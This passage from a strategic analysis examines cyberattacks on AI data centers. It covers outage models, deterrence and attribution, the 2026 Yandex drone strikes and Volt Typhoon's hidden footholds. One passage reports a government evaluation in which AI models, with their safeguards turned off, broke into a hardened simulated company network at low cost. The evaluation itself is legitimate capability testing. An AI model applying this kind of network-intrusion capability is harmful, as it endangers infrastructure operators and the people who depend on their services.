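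The second outage was shorter, and operators again restored power by hand. Their experience probably helped, but the attackers' mistakes may have helped too. A later analysis by Dragos, an industrial security firm, suggests that the attackers also tried and failed to cause lasting physical damage. Defenders obtained a copy of the malware, which was written specifically for substations. Dragos and another security firm, ESET, published analyses of it in 2017, so utilities in other countries could prepare for it too.

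In April 2022, Ukrainian responders working with ESET found a new version of that malware in an energy company's network. They reported that they had stopped the attack before it cut the power. An official thought an outage could have affected two million people. The earlier analyses helped ESET recognize the new version.

Six months later the group succeeded again. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that the attackers had not used malware written specifically for the grid, so defenders who knew the earlier versions had little to look for. The attackers may have had access for up to three months to the substation's controls, which ran software that its maker no longer supported. The outage coincided with a wave of Russian missile strikes on the grid, so its separate effect is hard to measure.

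Ukraine's defenders became much better at stopping a method they had seen but could not stop the group from returning with a new one. The lull between 2016 and 2022 also fits Axelrod and Iliev's model, since the stakes for Russia rose sharply when it invaded.

### Adding up repeated attacks

A simple model shows how much a series of attacks could achieve. Suppose the first attack costs the victim d days and each later attack keeps a fraction r of the previous one's effect. The second attack costs rd days, the third r²d, and so on. Everything after the first attack is a copy of the whole series, scaled down by r, so the total D satisfies D = d + rD. If r is less than 1, this gives:

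D = d/(1 − r)

The table uses a first outage of 14 days, the longer end of the usual range for a software attack when the operator has clean backups.

| Fraction of effect kept (r) | Second attack | Total after 3 attacks | Total after 10 attacks | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (single use) | 0 days | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| 0.5 | 7 days | 25 days | 28 days | 28 days |
| 0.8 | 11 days | 34 days | 62 days | 70 days |
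| 0.922 | 13 days | 39 days | 100 days | 180 days |
| 1 (no adaptation) | 14 days | 42 days | 140 days | None |

To make the victim lose 180 days in total, the attacker needs an r of about 0.92, meaning that each attack is only 8 percent less effective than the one before. Even then, the first ten attacks would cause little more than half of that loss. With an r of 0.5, the attacker could reach 180 days only if the first attack caused a loss of 90 days, which would probably require physical damage.

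These figures are days of downtime, and the delay to a project would be shorter if the developer could move work to other sites. If an attacker needed three months to find a new way in after each attack, ten attacks with an r of 0.8 would take almost two and a half years, and the site would be down for about 7 percent of that time.

Nobody has measured r for an AI facility. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the effectiveness of sabotage against AI projects as an open research question. One way to estimate r is to multiply the chance that the next attack succeeds by the length of the outage it would cause, relative to the previous one. Patches lower the chance of success, while better backups and practiced staff shorten the outage. If the next attack has a 50 percent chance of success and would cause an outage 70 percent as long as the previous one, r is 0.35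 and the limit is about 22 days.

Ukraine's first two outages lasted six hours and just over one hour, which implies an r of about 0.2. But that is a single ratio from two different targets, and the attack in October 2022 shows that r doesn't keep falling indefinitely. For software attacks on a competent AI developer, an r between 0.2 and 0.5 seems a reasonable guess, which would put the total between about 18 and 28 days.

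### When later attacks keep their effect

The model assumes that the attacker hits one target in much the same way each time, that the defender learns something from every attack, and that the defender finishes recovering before the next attack begins. Each assumption can be wrong, and when one is, the attacker usually benefits.

If an attacker has several openings and closing one leaves the others open, each starts its own series of outages. Three openings, each with a first outage of 14 days and an r of 0.5, could cause up to 84 days of outage in total. This probably overstates the total, because the operator would get better at restoring the site whichever opening the attacker used.

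Some equipment can't be patched. An operator can disconnect an old cooling controller, put it behind extra defenses or replace it, but until then a repeat attack might be almost as effective as the first. If repeat attacks lost none of their effect (r = 1), thirteen attacks would cause 182 days of disruption. A competent operator would almost certainly replace the controller, or run the cooling by hand, long before the thirteenth.

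If the attacker is still inside the network, the defender hasn't finished recovering from the first attack. A second attack could then destroy the repairs along with whatever survived the first time, which can make r greater than 1.

A second attack can also do more harm than the first if the first has used up the spares or the backup site. Amazon's Bahrain region went offline only when it lost a second zone, and an AI developer that had already installed its only spare transformer would be similarly exposed. The formula doesn't account for spares and backups running out, so it could badly underestimate the harm from a series of physically destructive attacks.

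The first attack may also have less effect than the attacker intended. MIRI expects operators to notice an attack on AI hardware and stop it before it reaches most of the machines, by turning off the power if necessary. One of its reasons is that AI hardware varies between operators and sites. That is a good argument about attacks on a country's whole AI industry, but a weaker one about a single site such as New Carlisle, where all the chips are the same type.

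### What AI changes

RAND's data end in 2016, when people did almost all of the searching for flaws. AI now does some of it cheaply. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. Experts had missed the weakness in two years of review. The model found it in 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, which was easy because nobody had deployed it yet.

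Axelrod and Iliev predicted that a more intensive search for flaws would reduce the Persistence of stored capabilities, because someone else would be more likely to find the same flaws. Owners would then use the capabilities sooner and for lower stakes. As an illustration, if AI made flaws expire ten times as fast as in RAND's data, their average life would fall from 6.9 years to about eight months, and their chance of surviving another year would fall from 87 percent to about 23 percent. In the version of the die example where the stakes double, the owner of a conspicuous attack should then use it on a roll of 2 or more, instead of waiting for a 5. Faster patching could therefore make a stockpile less useful but more likely to be used early, as Krepinevich feared.

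AI also makes it easier for attackers to find a new way in after losing one. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had hardened the network and not deliberately planted a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. As recently as April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

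The models had advantages that a real attacker might not have. The institute had turned off their safeguards, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. The test therefore can't show whether a model could get back in after defenders noticed it and started closing openings, which is what r depends on. But if searching for a new opening costs an attacker a few hundred dollars, losing the old one matters much less.

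The number of flaws in software also matters. Ablon and Bogart point out that independent researchers might rarely find the same flaw either because there are so many or because each is so hard to find. If flaws are scarce, AI could help defenders find and fix most of them, and r would fall. If they are plentiful, patching one does little to stop an attacker from finding another. Axelrod and Iliev favored the view that flaws are plentiful, citing more than 400 serious problems found in the Firefox browser over three years and more than 800 in Chrome. They also noted that new versions keep adding flaws. AI could eventually search each new version thoroughly before its release, but older equipment would keep the flaws it already has.

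So far, most attackers seem to be using AI to exploit slow patching. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not as a new kind of attack, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The report mostly concerns criminals looking for easy targets, so it is weak evidence about a state targeting one well-defended AI site.

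Frontier AI developers have an unusual advantage as defenders because they can use their best models to check their own systems before anyone else has access to those models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that models anyone can download reach similar abilities about half a year later. A developer can use that time to find and fix flaws in its own software, though a rival state may have better models than the public ones. The companies that supply the developer's pumps, breakers and water may not use the time as well.

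Hurrying to patch flaws can also break systems. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or a common cause. But organizations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of patching.

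An AI developer would face the same choice after an attack. It could install an untested patch on 12,500 servers at once and risk causing a second outage, or test the patch on a few machines first and leave the rest exposed. It can safely shorten the time its servers stay exposed only if it keeps a small test cluster that closely matches the main one and can quickly undo a bad update.

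## Would a threat to retaliate be believed?

Backups and patches limit what an attack achieves, but they cost the attacker little beyond the capability it has used. Deterrence by punishment adds a further cost, which works only if the attacker expects to lose more than it gains:

A × W × E × C > G

- A is the probability that the victim attributes the attack to the right state.
- W, for will, is the probability that the victim then chooses to retaliate.
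- E is the probability that the retaliation has the intended effect.
- C is the cost to the attacker if it does.
- G is the attacker's gain from the attack.

All five are the attacker's own estimates.

Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker puts A at 0.7, W at 0.5 and E at 0.6. Each probability is at least 0.5, but their product is only 0.21, so the threatened harm has to be nearly five times the gain to deter the attack.

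| Attacker's estimates | A × W × E | Cost needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0.7, W = 0.5, E = 0.6 | 0.21 | 4.8 |
| Attribution rises to 0.9 | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| Effect rises to 0.9 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Will rises to 0.9 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| All three at 0.9 | 0.73 | 1.4 |

An equal reply would often be too weak to deter an attack. Suppose an attack closes an AI facility for ten days, and the attacker values that as much as ten days of its own computing. If the victim replies by closing a similar site for ten days, C equals G, and the condition fails unless all three probabilities are 1. With a product of 0.21, the reply would have to last about 48 days, but a software attack usually disrupts an operator with clean backups for only a week or two. An equal reply could still deter an attacker that gains much less than its victim loses. If the attacker valued the ten-day outage at only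 two days of its own computing, a ten-day reply would be just enough.

Differences in the size of facilities make it even harder to retaliate in kind. If a Chinese attack closed Colossus 2 for a week, the United States would have to close Huawei's much smaller site at Horinger for about 68 weeks to cause a loss of computing 4.8 times as large. China might value its scarcer chips more highly, in which case a shorter closure would be enough, but it would probably still have to be longer than a cyberattack could cause.

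Nye (2017), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, argues that a state can threaten to punish a cyberattack by any means, and that the nuclear analogy misleads people into expecting another cyberattack in response. He lists denial, norms and entanglement as other ways to prevent harm. Entanglement means that the attacker depends on what it would be attacking, for example because its own companies use the same cloud services. The attack would then harm the attacker even if nobody identified it.

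### Attribution and its speed

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that attribution gets easier as the target becomes more valuable. An attack on a well-defended target takes long preparation and many steps, any of which can leave evidence. The victim also has more reason to pay for a thorough investigation. On this view, small attacks will often go unpunished, but a state that shut down New Carlisle should expect the United States to identify it.

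That argument is persuasive for a prolonged operation against a frontier site, though it doesn't guarantee that the attacker will be identified. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers who erased Beget's cloud. AI may also weaken the argument, because an attacker that uses a widely available model to carry out the operation may leave fewer traces of its own habits.

Slow attribution can also make a threat to retaliate harder to believe. The FBI named North Korea 25 days after the attack on Sony Pictures came to light in November 2014. Britain and the United States took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya. An AI facility with good backups would probably be running again sooner than that in either case. The government would then be asking the public to accept the risks of retaliation over damage the company had already repaired.

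Intelligence agencies may know who carried out an attack much sooner, but a government that wants support from its allies has to show them evidence, and doing so can expose how the agencies got it. Covert retaliation avoids this problem, but it doesn't deter other potential attackers if they don't see it.

A government under pressure to act quickly may also punish the wrong state. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* describes a game-theoretic analysis of this risk. It recommends aggressive retaliation when attribution is clear and restraint when it is not, because aggression in every case works less well.

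One reason is that punishment deters a state only if the state can avoid it by not attacking. Suppose a rival thinks it has a 0.7 chance of being blamed if it attacks, and a 0.2 chance of being blamed for someone else's attack if it doesn't. Attacking then raises its chance of blame by only 0.5. With W and E unchanged, the product falls from 0.21 to 0.15, and the threatened punishment has to be 6.7 times the gain to deter the attack.

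### Will and proportion

A government that knows who attacked it may still decide to do nothing. In *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*, Libicki (2018) describes a range of suitable reprisals for each offense. A weaker reprisal doesn't hurt enough to deter, and the threat of a stronger one isn't credible because the attacker can retaliate in turn and knows that the victim will hesitate to start a large exchange over a small injury. Libicki thinks the United States might accept a smaller exchange to preserve its reputation with other countries.

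For an attack on an AI facility, that range could be very narrow or empty. Proportionality suggests imposing a loss similar to the damage, while the example above requires a loss almost five times the attacker's gain. Both are possible only if the attacker gains much less than the victim loses, or if the victim is confident enough that it can identify the attacker and that its weapons will work to reduce that multiple.

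The victim's identity also affects whether a threat to retaliate is believable. Most of the largest AI sites belong to private companies, and Libicki notes that cyberattacks mainly cause financial damage rather than deaths. A ten-day shutdown would reduce the owner's revenue and might slightly shorten the American lead in AI. A president could reasonably decide that this harm does not justify risking a confrontation with a nuclear power. The company might also prefer to keep the attack quiet, especially if it does business in the attacker's country.

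But governments increasingly treat frontier AI as a strategic asset, and they might react more strongly to an attack on it than to one on an ordinary business. An attacker can't be sure which view a government will take, so W probably isn't close to zero. W would be higher if the outage lasted months, and higher still if military work depended on the site.

International commitments also constrain how the United States can retaliate. It has endorsed a United Nations norm against peacetime cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and Libicki points out that many useful targets for retaliation are critical infrastructure. He adds that governments that ignore the norm may expect the United States to ignore it too, in which case the endorsement would do little to make the threat less believable.

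A cyber option can weaken deterrence overall. Libicki argues that a rival might once have feared an air strike or a blockade, but if Washington talks constantly about its ability to respond by cyberattack, the rival may conclude that these more painful options are no longer under consideration.

### Whether the reply would work, and how to prove it

Libicki gives several reasons why the effects of cyberattacks are less predictable than those of missiles. The target doesn't know what the retaliator can do. The retaliator sees only part of the target's defenses and may not know whether it can get into a particular system until it tries. Neither side knows how long recovery would take, and Libicki treats the pain of a cyberattack as roughly proportional to recovery time.

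Libicki expects uncertainty about a retaliatory cyberattack mostly to reassure an attacker, because leaders who are considering aggression tend to be optimists. They can more easily convince themselves that a cyberattack will fail or do little damage than that an air raid will. If two threats have the same expected damage, the more predictable one should therefore deter better. But leaders sometimes assume the worst. Libicki believes Iran's leaders ended their war with Iraq in 1988 partly because they mistook the accidental American shooting-down of an Iranian airliner for the start of a deliberate intervention.

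The retaliator could try to remove the doubt by showing what it can do. Libicki (2013) writes in *Brandishing cyberattack capabilities* that deterrence requires others to have a good idea of the possible reprisals, but that cyber capabilities are hard to demonstrate. Parading a missile doesn't make it less effective, but a state that proved it could enter a rival's AI facility would show the rival what to repair.

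A demonstration could weaken the threat to retaliate. Suppose it raised the attacker's estimate of W from 0.5 to 0.8 because it showed resolve, but lowered E from 0.6 to 0.2 because defenders then closed the opening. The product would fall from 0.21 to 0.11, and the harm needed to deter the attack would rise from 4.8 to 8.9 times the attacker's gain.

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan reached a similar conclusion about coercion generally in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017). They found that cyber operations have limited power to coerce by themselves, partly because secrecy makes it hard to send a clear and believable signal, and are more useful when combined with other kinds of pressure. In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), they added that a government that wants to retaliate may have no suitable option, because access to an important network takes long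 preparation and the access it already has may suit a different crisis.

A vaguer threat avoids some of these problems. Libicki notes that a president need not name a target in advance, as long as other countries understand that angering the United States could bring any of several reprisals. Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's disclosures had already given the American arsenal an impressive reputation. That reputation raises the general fear of retaliation without revealing a particular way into a rival's systems. But a rival could learn little from it about whether the United States could keep a specific AI site closed for 48 days, or would still have access after the first attack.

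### How states have answered damaging attacks

Governments have usually answered damaging cyberattacks with accusations, sanctions and criminal charges.

| Attack | Time until a government publicly blamed the attacker | Public response |
|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, United States, November 2014 | 25 days | US sanctions on three North Korean organizations and ten people; charges against one man in 2018 |
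| NotPetya, worldwide, June 2017 | Almost 8 months | US sanctions in March 2018; charges against six Russian officers in October 2020 |
| Government systems, Albania, July 2022 | 8 weeks | Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran |
| Energy sites, Poland, December 2025 | Under 3 weeks | The government initially pressed for stricter security rules |

A government may respond to a cyberattack even when the target is privately owned. President Obama promised a proportional response to the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, which the US government blamed on North Korea. North Korea's internet connections failed for several hours that December, but the US government never claimed responsibility, and the cause remains unclear.

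The White House estimated the worldwide damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. The United States imposed sanctions for the attack in March 2018, but they also covered Russian election interference, so it is hard to say how much of the penalty was for the malware. The sanctions did not stop the military hackers behind NotPetya, who attacked Ukraine's grid again in 2022.

Albania's response was unusually severe, but within days another cyberattack hit its border-control system, and the government blamed Iran again. In Poland, attackers damaged control equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms and tried to wipe computers at a large heating plant, but electricity and heat kept flowing. Investigators pointed to Russia but disagreed about which of its intelligence services was responsible. That disagreement would matter for criminal charges, but much less for deciding whether to retaliate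 against the Russian state.

Libicki found no case, as of 2018, of the United States openly using a cyberattack to retaliate. Other countries had been more willing to do so. He cites Iran's attacks on the websites of American banks, which it almost certainly carried out in response to Stuxnet, and a Chinese attack on the software site GitHub, which had given people in China a way to read the New York Times.

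A year later, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and officials told reporters that the military had attacked Iranian computers. The episode fits Libicki's suspicion that a cyber option can replace a harsher one, and suggests that American restraint in cyberspace is less firm than it looked in 2018.

A rival reading this record would probably expect an attack on an AI facility to bring sanctions and perhaps a covert reply, which might do little further harm to a state already under heavy sanctions. But the record contains only attacks that happened, so it can't show whether fear of a military response has kept states from causing longer or deadlier disruptions. An attack that disabled a frontier AI site for months would also be outside the range of cases in the table.

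### What American policy threatens

The most extreme American threat is nuclear. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review reserved nuclear weapons for extreme circumstances, which it said could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks, such as attacks on civilian infrastructure. Many readers took this to cover a devastating cyberattack, although the passage didn't mention cyberattacks. The 2022 review also left room for a nuclear response to a narrow range of very damaging non-nuclear attacks.

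In theory, even a tiny chance of a nuclear response could satisfy the punishment condition. If the cost were 10,000 times the gain, then A = 0.7, W = 0.001 and E = 1 would give an expected cost of seven times the gain. But this works only if the attacker's leaders treat a one-in-a-thousand chance differently from no chance. For an outage that killed nobody and ended in two weeks, they would almost certainly treat the chance as zero. Threatening a nuclear response to such an outage could also make Washington's nuclear threats less believable when it means them.

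The Trump administration's cyber strategy of March 2026 is more relevant to AI facilities. It lists data centers among the infrastructure the United States intends to harden, and it states that American responses won't be confined to cyberspace. It doesn't specify how long or how damaging an outage would have to be before the United States retaliated. This vagueness prevents an attacker from safely going right up to a known limit, but it also lets an optimistic attacker assume that a two-week outage wouldn't provoke retaliation.

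### The Yandex strikes

In October 2026 Ukraine carried out the clearest retaliation yet for attacks on data centers. After Russia had spent the previous month striking data centers and telecommunications sites in Ukraine, Ukrainian drones hit three sites belonging to Yandex, Russia's leading AI and technology company. Benson (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that Kyiv described the strikes as retaliation. President Zelensky said Ukraine "responds in mirror-like fashion", according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*.

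The table lists the main strikes. Their sequence comes from The Kyiv Independent's *Data center in occupied Donetsk destroyed, expert says* and Mediasat's *Russia damages another Kyiv data center, GigaCenter* (2026), and information on most of the effects comes from company statements.

| Date, 2026 | Attacker | Target | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | Russia | Kyiv site used by the internet provider Utels | Lost power; most customers back in about 2 hours |
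| October 1 | Russia | Parkovyi, Kyiv | Out of service; customers' data moved to the EU |
| October 8 | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire; complete shutdown |
| October 9 | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Partial shutdown |
| October 11 | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown |
| October 14 | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo | Bank reported no effect on operations |
| October 18 | Ukraine | VK, St. Petersburg area | Company said services stayed available |
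| October 19 | Russia | Datagroup, Kyiv | Destroyed beyond repair |
| October 20 | Russia | GigaCenter, Kyiv | Damaged |
| December 2 | Russia | Data center in Dnipro | Extent of damage unknown |

According to Cyprus Mail's *Drones hit Yandex site in first major attack on Russian data hub* (2026), Sasovo held tens of thousands of servers and two of the three supercomputers Yandex uses to develop AI. The Vladimir site drew about 40 to 50 megawatts, roughly a twentieth of the IT power at New Carlisle. Its loss disrupted more than 80 services, including access to Yandex's language model. Payments, ride-hailing and online shops failed across Russia, and some courts reportedly postponed hearings. Yandex had practiced for losing one of its six data centers but lost the use of two and part of a third within four days, according to The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers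 disrupt key services*.

Most experts quoted there expected repairs to take months or years, but Yandex announced on October 29, three weeks after the first strike, that the key functions of all its services were working, Vedomosti reported. Engineers opened a replacement cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months, according to a later Vedomosti article, *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data, but Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reported that 2.84 percent of cloud customers' data was permanently lost.

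The Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set back Russia's AI work but to have minimal effect on the global AI race, because Russia was already far behind the United States and China.

Ukraine's retaliation didn't end the attacks. Russia destroyed Datagroup's site the day after the VK strike and damaged GigaCenter a day later. *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, uses defense ministry reports to count five data centers hit in October, including some hit before the Yandex strikes. CNews reported that Russia announced the Dnipro strike on December 2. We can't tell from these figures whether Russia would have struck more sites if Ukraine had done nothing.

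Russia also responded by making its data centers more resilient. On November 2 President Putin ordered commercial data center operators to set aside 10 percent of their capacity, partly to keep approved services running after attacks. Yandex began distributing its infrastructure more widely.

### Why the exchange says little about peacetime cyberattacks

The Yandex strikes seem at first to be strong evidence against deterrence by punishment, because Russia continued even though A, W and E were all close to 1. Nobody doubted who had launched the drones, Ukraine had clearly shown its will to strike, and the strikes did serious damage.

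But Russia had little reason to think that stopping its attacks on Ukraine's data centers would have spared its own. Ukraine was already striking Russian refineries, ports and warehouses, and had its own military reasons to hit Russian computing facilities. If Russia expected strikes on its data centers whatever it did, the threat of retaliation gave it little extra reason not to attack Ukraine's. Two governments at peace can still threaten each other with strikes they would not otherwise carry out.

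On October 11, the day of the Vladimir strike, Zelensky offered to stop attacking Russian refineries if Moscow stopped attacking Ukraine's energy system. Trump announced an "energy ceasefire" the same day, but Kyiv reported further Russian strikes afterward, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says Russia and Ukraine agree to an ‘energy ceasefire’*. That failure is better evidence about the lack of trust between two countries at war than about whether a threat can protect a data center.

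Russia also had more to lose than Ukraine from an exchange of strikes on data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* explains that much of Ukraine's digital infrastructure runs on Amazon's cloud and can move abroad, while Russia relies on a few domestic providers. Between the United States and China, the country with more of its computing in a few large sites would likewise have more to lose.

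A peacetime threat would be less credible than Ukraine's for several reasons. A cyberattack is harder to attribute than a drone strike, its effects usually don't last as long, and a vulnerability used to retaliate once may not work again. A government at peace also has to consider whether retaliating would start a war, whereas Ukraine was already in one.

A threat to retaliate by force would also face legal doubts. In UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, the legal scholar Kubo Mačák explains that a data center is a lawful military target only if it contributes effectively to military operations and its destruction brings a definite military advantage. Joseph Jarnacki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organization, thinks the Yandex strikes probably broke international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. A government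 at peace would need an even stronger justification for attacking a civilian AI site by force.

Other differences favor deterrence in peacetime. An attacker could lose trade, diplomatic relations and peace, most of which Russia had already lost with Ukraine.

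## Would the means of retaliation survive the first attack?

A government can retaliate only with the forces it still has after the first attack. An attack on an AI computing facility would leave most of those forces intact, but the attacker can also search its own networks and remove any access the victim has to them.

### What a cyber reply needs

A cyberattack in reply needs five things. An attack on an AI compute facility directly removes only the computing power at that site.

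| Component | What it consists of | Would an attack on AI compute facilities remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | People who plan and run the operation | No |
| Command links | Leaders who can authorize it and secure channels to the operators | No, unless the attack also reached government networks |
| Tools | Attack software and knowledge of the flaws it uses | No, if the owner keeps copies elsewhere |
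| Working access | Footholds in the adversary's networks and a covert route to them | No, but the adversary can remove them separately |
| Computing power | Chips to run AI models, if the operation relies on them | Yes, at that site |

China has too many hackers for an attack on data centers to disable them. *Taking a Bigger Byte* (Lin 2026) quotes a former FBI director's estimate that Chinese hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to one, even if all of that staff worked on China. Lin runs a cyber company and wants Washington to attack Chinese hackers' infrastructure continuously, so he has a reason to present the threat as large, but even a tenth as many hackers would be enough to retaliate.

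The chain of command for retaliation can break down even without an attack. In January 2026 Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, the nominee to lead US Cyber Command, told senators that civilian leaders decide whether to use offensive cyber tools, according to The Siasat Daily's *US warns cyber war already underway*. At the same hearing, a senator complained that the command had gone months without a confirmed leader.

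Iran's recent experience is the closest thing to a real test. The U.S. Intelligence Community's 2026 annual threat assessment concludes that during the 12-day war of 2025 Iran struggled to defend itself against Israeli cyberattacks and to respond in kind. On March 11, 2026, a hacking group linked to Iran claimed an attack on an American medical technology company, evidently Stryker, as retaliation for American attacks on Iran, and said it had erased 200,000 systems.

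Iran could still carry out harmful cyberattacks, though probably not against the targets it would have preferred. The assessment doesn't say whether Israel's attacks had damaged Iran's cyber forces or whether those forces had never been able to get into well-defended Israeli networks. Either way, a state that planned to retaliate for an attack on its AI site by shutting down a rival's AI site might be able to reach only a less protected target, such as a hospital supplier.

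### Why hidden access is fragile

Pre-placed access is a hidden foothold in an adversary's network that a state keeps for later use. Lin explains that operators stay inside a network to learn how it works, who uses it and how its owner restores service. A good foothold can therefore take years to prepare. If the network's owner removes the operators, they keep much of what they learned but need a new way in before they can use it.

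A foothold in an enemy's network sits on the enemy's own equipment, unlike a missile submarine, which hides in the open ocean. The enemy can search for the foothold in peacetime, fix the flaw that let the intruder in, or remove it by chance when replacing the machine. A state planning a first attack also chooses the date, so it can clean its networks beforehand. In a crisis, it can disconnect important systems altogether, which would normally be too disruptive.

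If intensive searching during a crisis gives each foothold a 10 percent chance of discovery per day, a foothold has about a 48 percent chance of lasting one week and a 23 percent chance of lasting two. Its owner may therefore want to use it before the defender finds it. The same foothold could serve for a first attack or for retaliation, so a defender who finds one can't tell which its owner intended. The defender may take it as a sign that an attack is coming, and then has a reason to hurry too.

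This pressure is probably weaker than the pressure to use a vulnerable nuclear force early. A state that loses a foothold can look for another, and using one early could start the war it hoped to avoid. The pressure is serious mainly when leaders already think war is almost certain.

Doubt about one's own networks may even encourage caution, as the political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). If each side suspects that intruders are hiding in its military systems, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work, so both have a little more reason not to start one. Fearon limits the point to cases where the two sides have penetrated each other's systems about equally.

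### Volt Typhoon

The best-documented example of pre-placed access is that of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government. In February, the US civilian cyber agency CISA (2024) and its partners warned that the group was positioning itself to disrupt or destroy US critical infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict. The TSA (2024), which regulates pipeline and rail security, listed communications, energy, transportation and water among the sectors where the government had confirmed break-ins. The group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years, according to CISA, and it continued to spend resources on maintaining that access.

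In the best-known American countermeasure, the FBI in December 2023 disrupted a botnet, a network of hijacked office and home routers that the hackers used to reach their footholds and disguise their traffic. The operation left the footholds in place, so the utilities and other victims still had to find and remove intruders from their own systems. No public count shows how many succeeded.

Volt Typhoon's apparent slowdown after the FBI operation was poor evidence that the group had lost its access. Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024) reported that the hackers quickly set up new servers, but researchers saw no traffic moving across them until September 2024. In October 2026, researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen reported that the group had another network, which Lumen called Silent Train. The hackers began building it before the FBI operation and used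 it more afterward, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026).

Silent Train is hard to remove because the hijacked devices it runs on keep changing. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the hackers could assemble a new chain of hijacked devices in under two minutes and that a session lasted about four hours on average. Lumen has notified hundreds of victims, and its lead researcher warned that this was not a complete count.

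The group also seems to have kept gaining access to systems. The industrial security firm Dragos, whose findings SoylentNews reproduced, reported that a group closely linked to Volt Typhoon was still embedding itself in American utilities in 2025. Dragos's chief executive said the intruders had reached the systems that control physical processes and had gathered information useful only for disruption. Dragos sells protection for those systems, but its account agrees with the government's. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who say the hackers have also affected Energy Department facilities.

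In 2026, American officials described the danger as continuing. In January, CISA's acting director told Congress that China's cyber strategy is built around pre-positioning, according to IANS's *China remains most persistent cyber threat to American civilian infrastructure*. The March threat assessment concludes that both China and Russia are still pre-positioning. Its cyber section no longer names Volt Typhoon, which the 2025 edition did, as MeriTalk reported. Lin quotes another passage, on the consequences of American intervention in a conflict over Taiwan: "significant but recoverable disruptions to the transportation sector from Chinese cyber attacks". "Recoverable" fits the record of earlier attacks, most of which disrupted services for days or weeks.

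None of these reports names an AI computing facility among the victims. But the hackers concentrated on Hawaii, California and Texas, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). OpenAI's largest site is in Texas, and a foothold in a utility that serves an AI site could be nearly as useful to the hackers as one in the site itself.

Volt Typhoon's record is encouraging for a state that wants a secure second strike. The group kept working access through more than three years of public exposure, police action and repeated warnings, partly by preparing a second route before it lost the first. But this was in peacetime, when American utilities had to keep running and many lacked the staff to search thoroughly. There is no comparable public information about American access to Chinese networks, which may be easier or harder to keep.

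### How many footholds are enough?

A state can insure against discovery by keeping several footholds. Let s be the chance that a foothold survives until the state needs it, w the chance that an attack through a surviving foothold works, and n the number of footholds. If they survive or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − sw)ⁿ

Suppose s is 0.5 and w is 0.6. Each foothold then has a 0.3 chance of success and a 0.7 chance of failure. With five footholds, the chance that all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.83.

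Footholds often share a weakness, though. If the operators used one flaw in a widely sold product to enter all five networks, a single patch could shut them out of all five. If there is an even chance that one fix removes every foothold, the chance of at least one success falls by half, from 0.83 to about 0.42.

| Footholds | Chance of at least one success if independent | With an even chance of a common fix |
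|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 20 | Over 0.99 | 0.50 |

Adding footholds of the same kind can never raise the chance of at least one success above 0.5, because half the time the fix removes them all. Spreading footholds across different products helps more. If three of the five depend on one product and two on another, and each product has a separate even chance of being fixed, the chance of at least one success rises from 0.42 to 0.50. Volt Typhoon appears to understand this, as Kapko reports that it has used more than 27 classes of device from many manufacturers.

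The victim might also need to close at least two sites, because a single ten-day closure would rarely outweigh the attacker's gains. With five independent footholds, the chance of two or more successes is only 0.47, and with the possible common fix it is 0.24.

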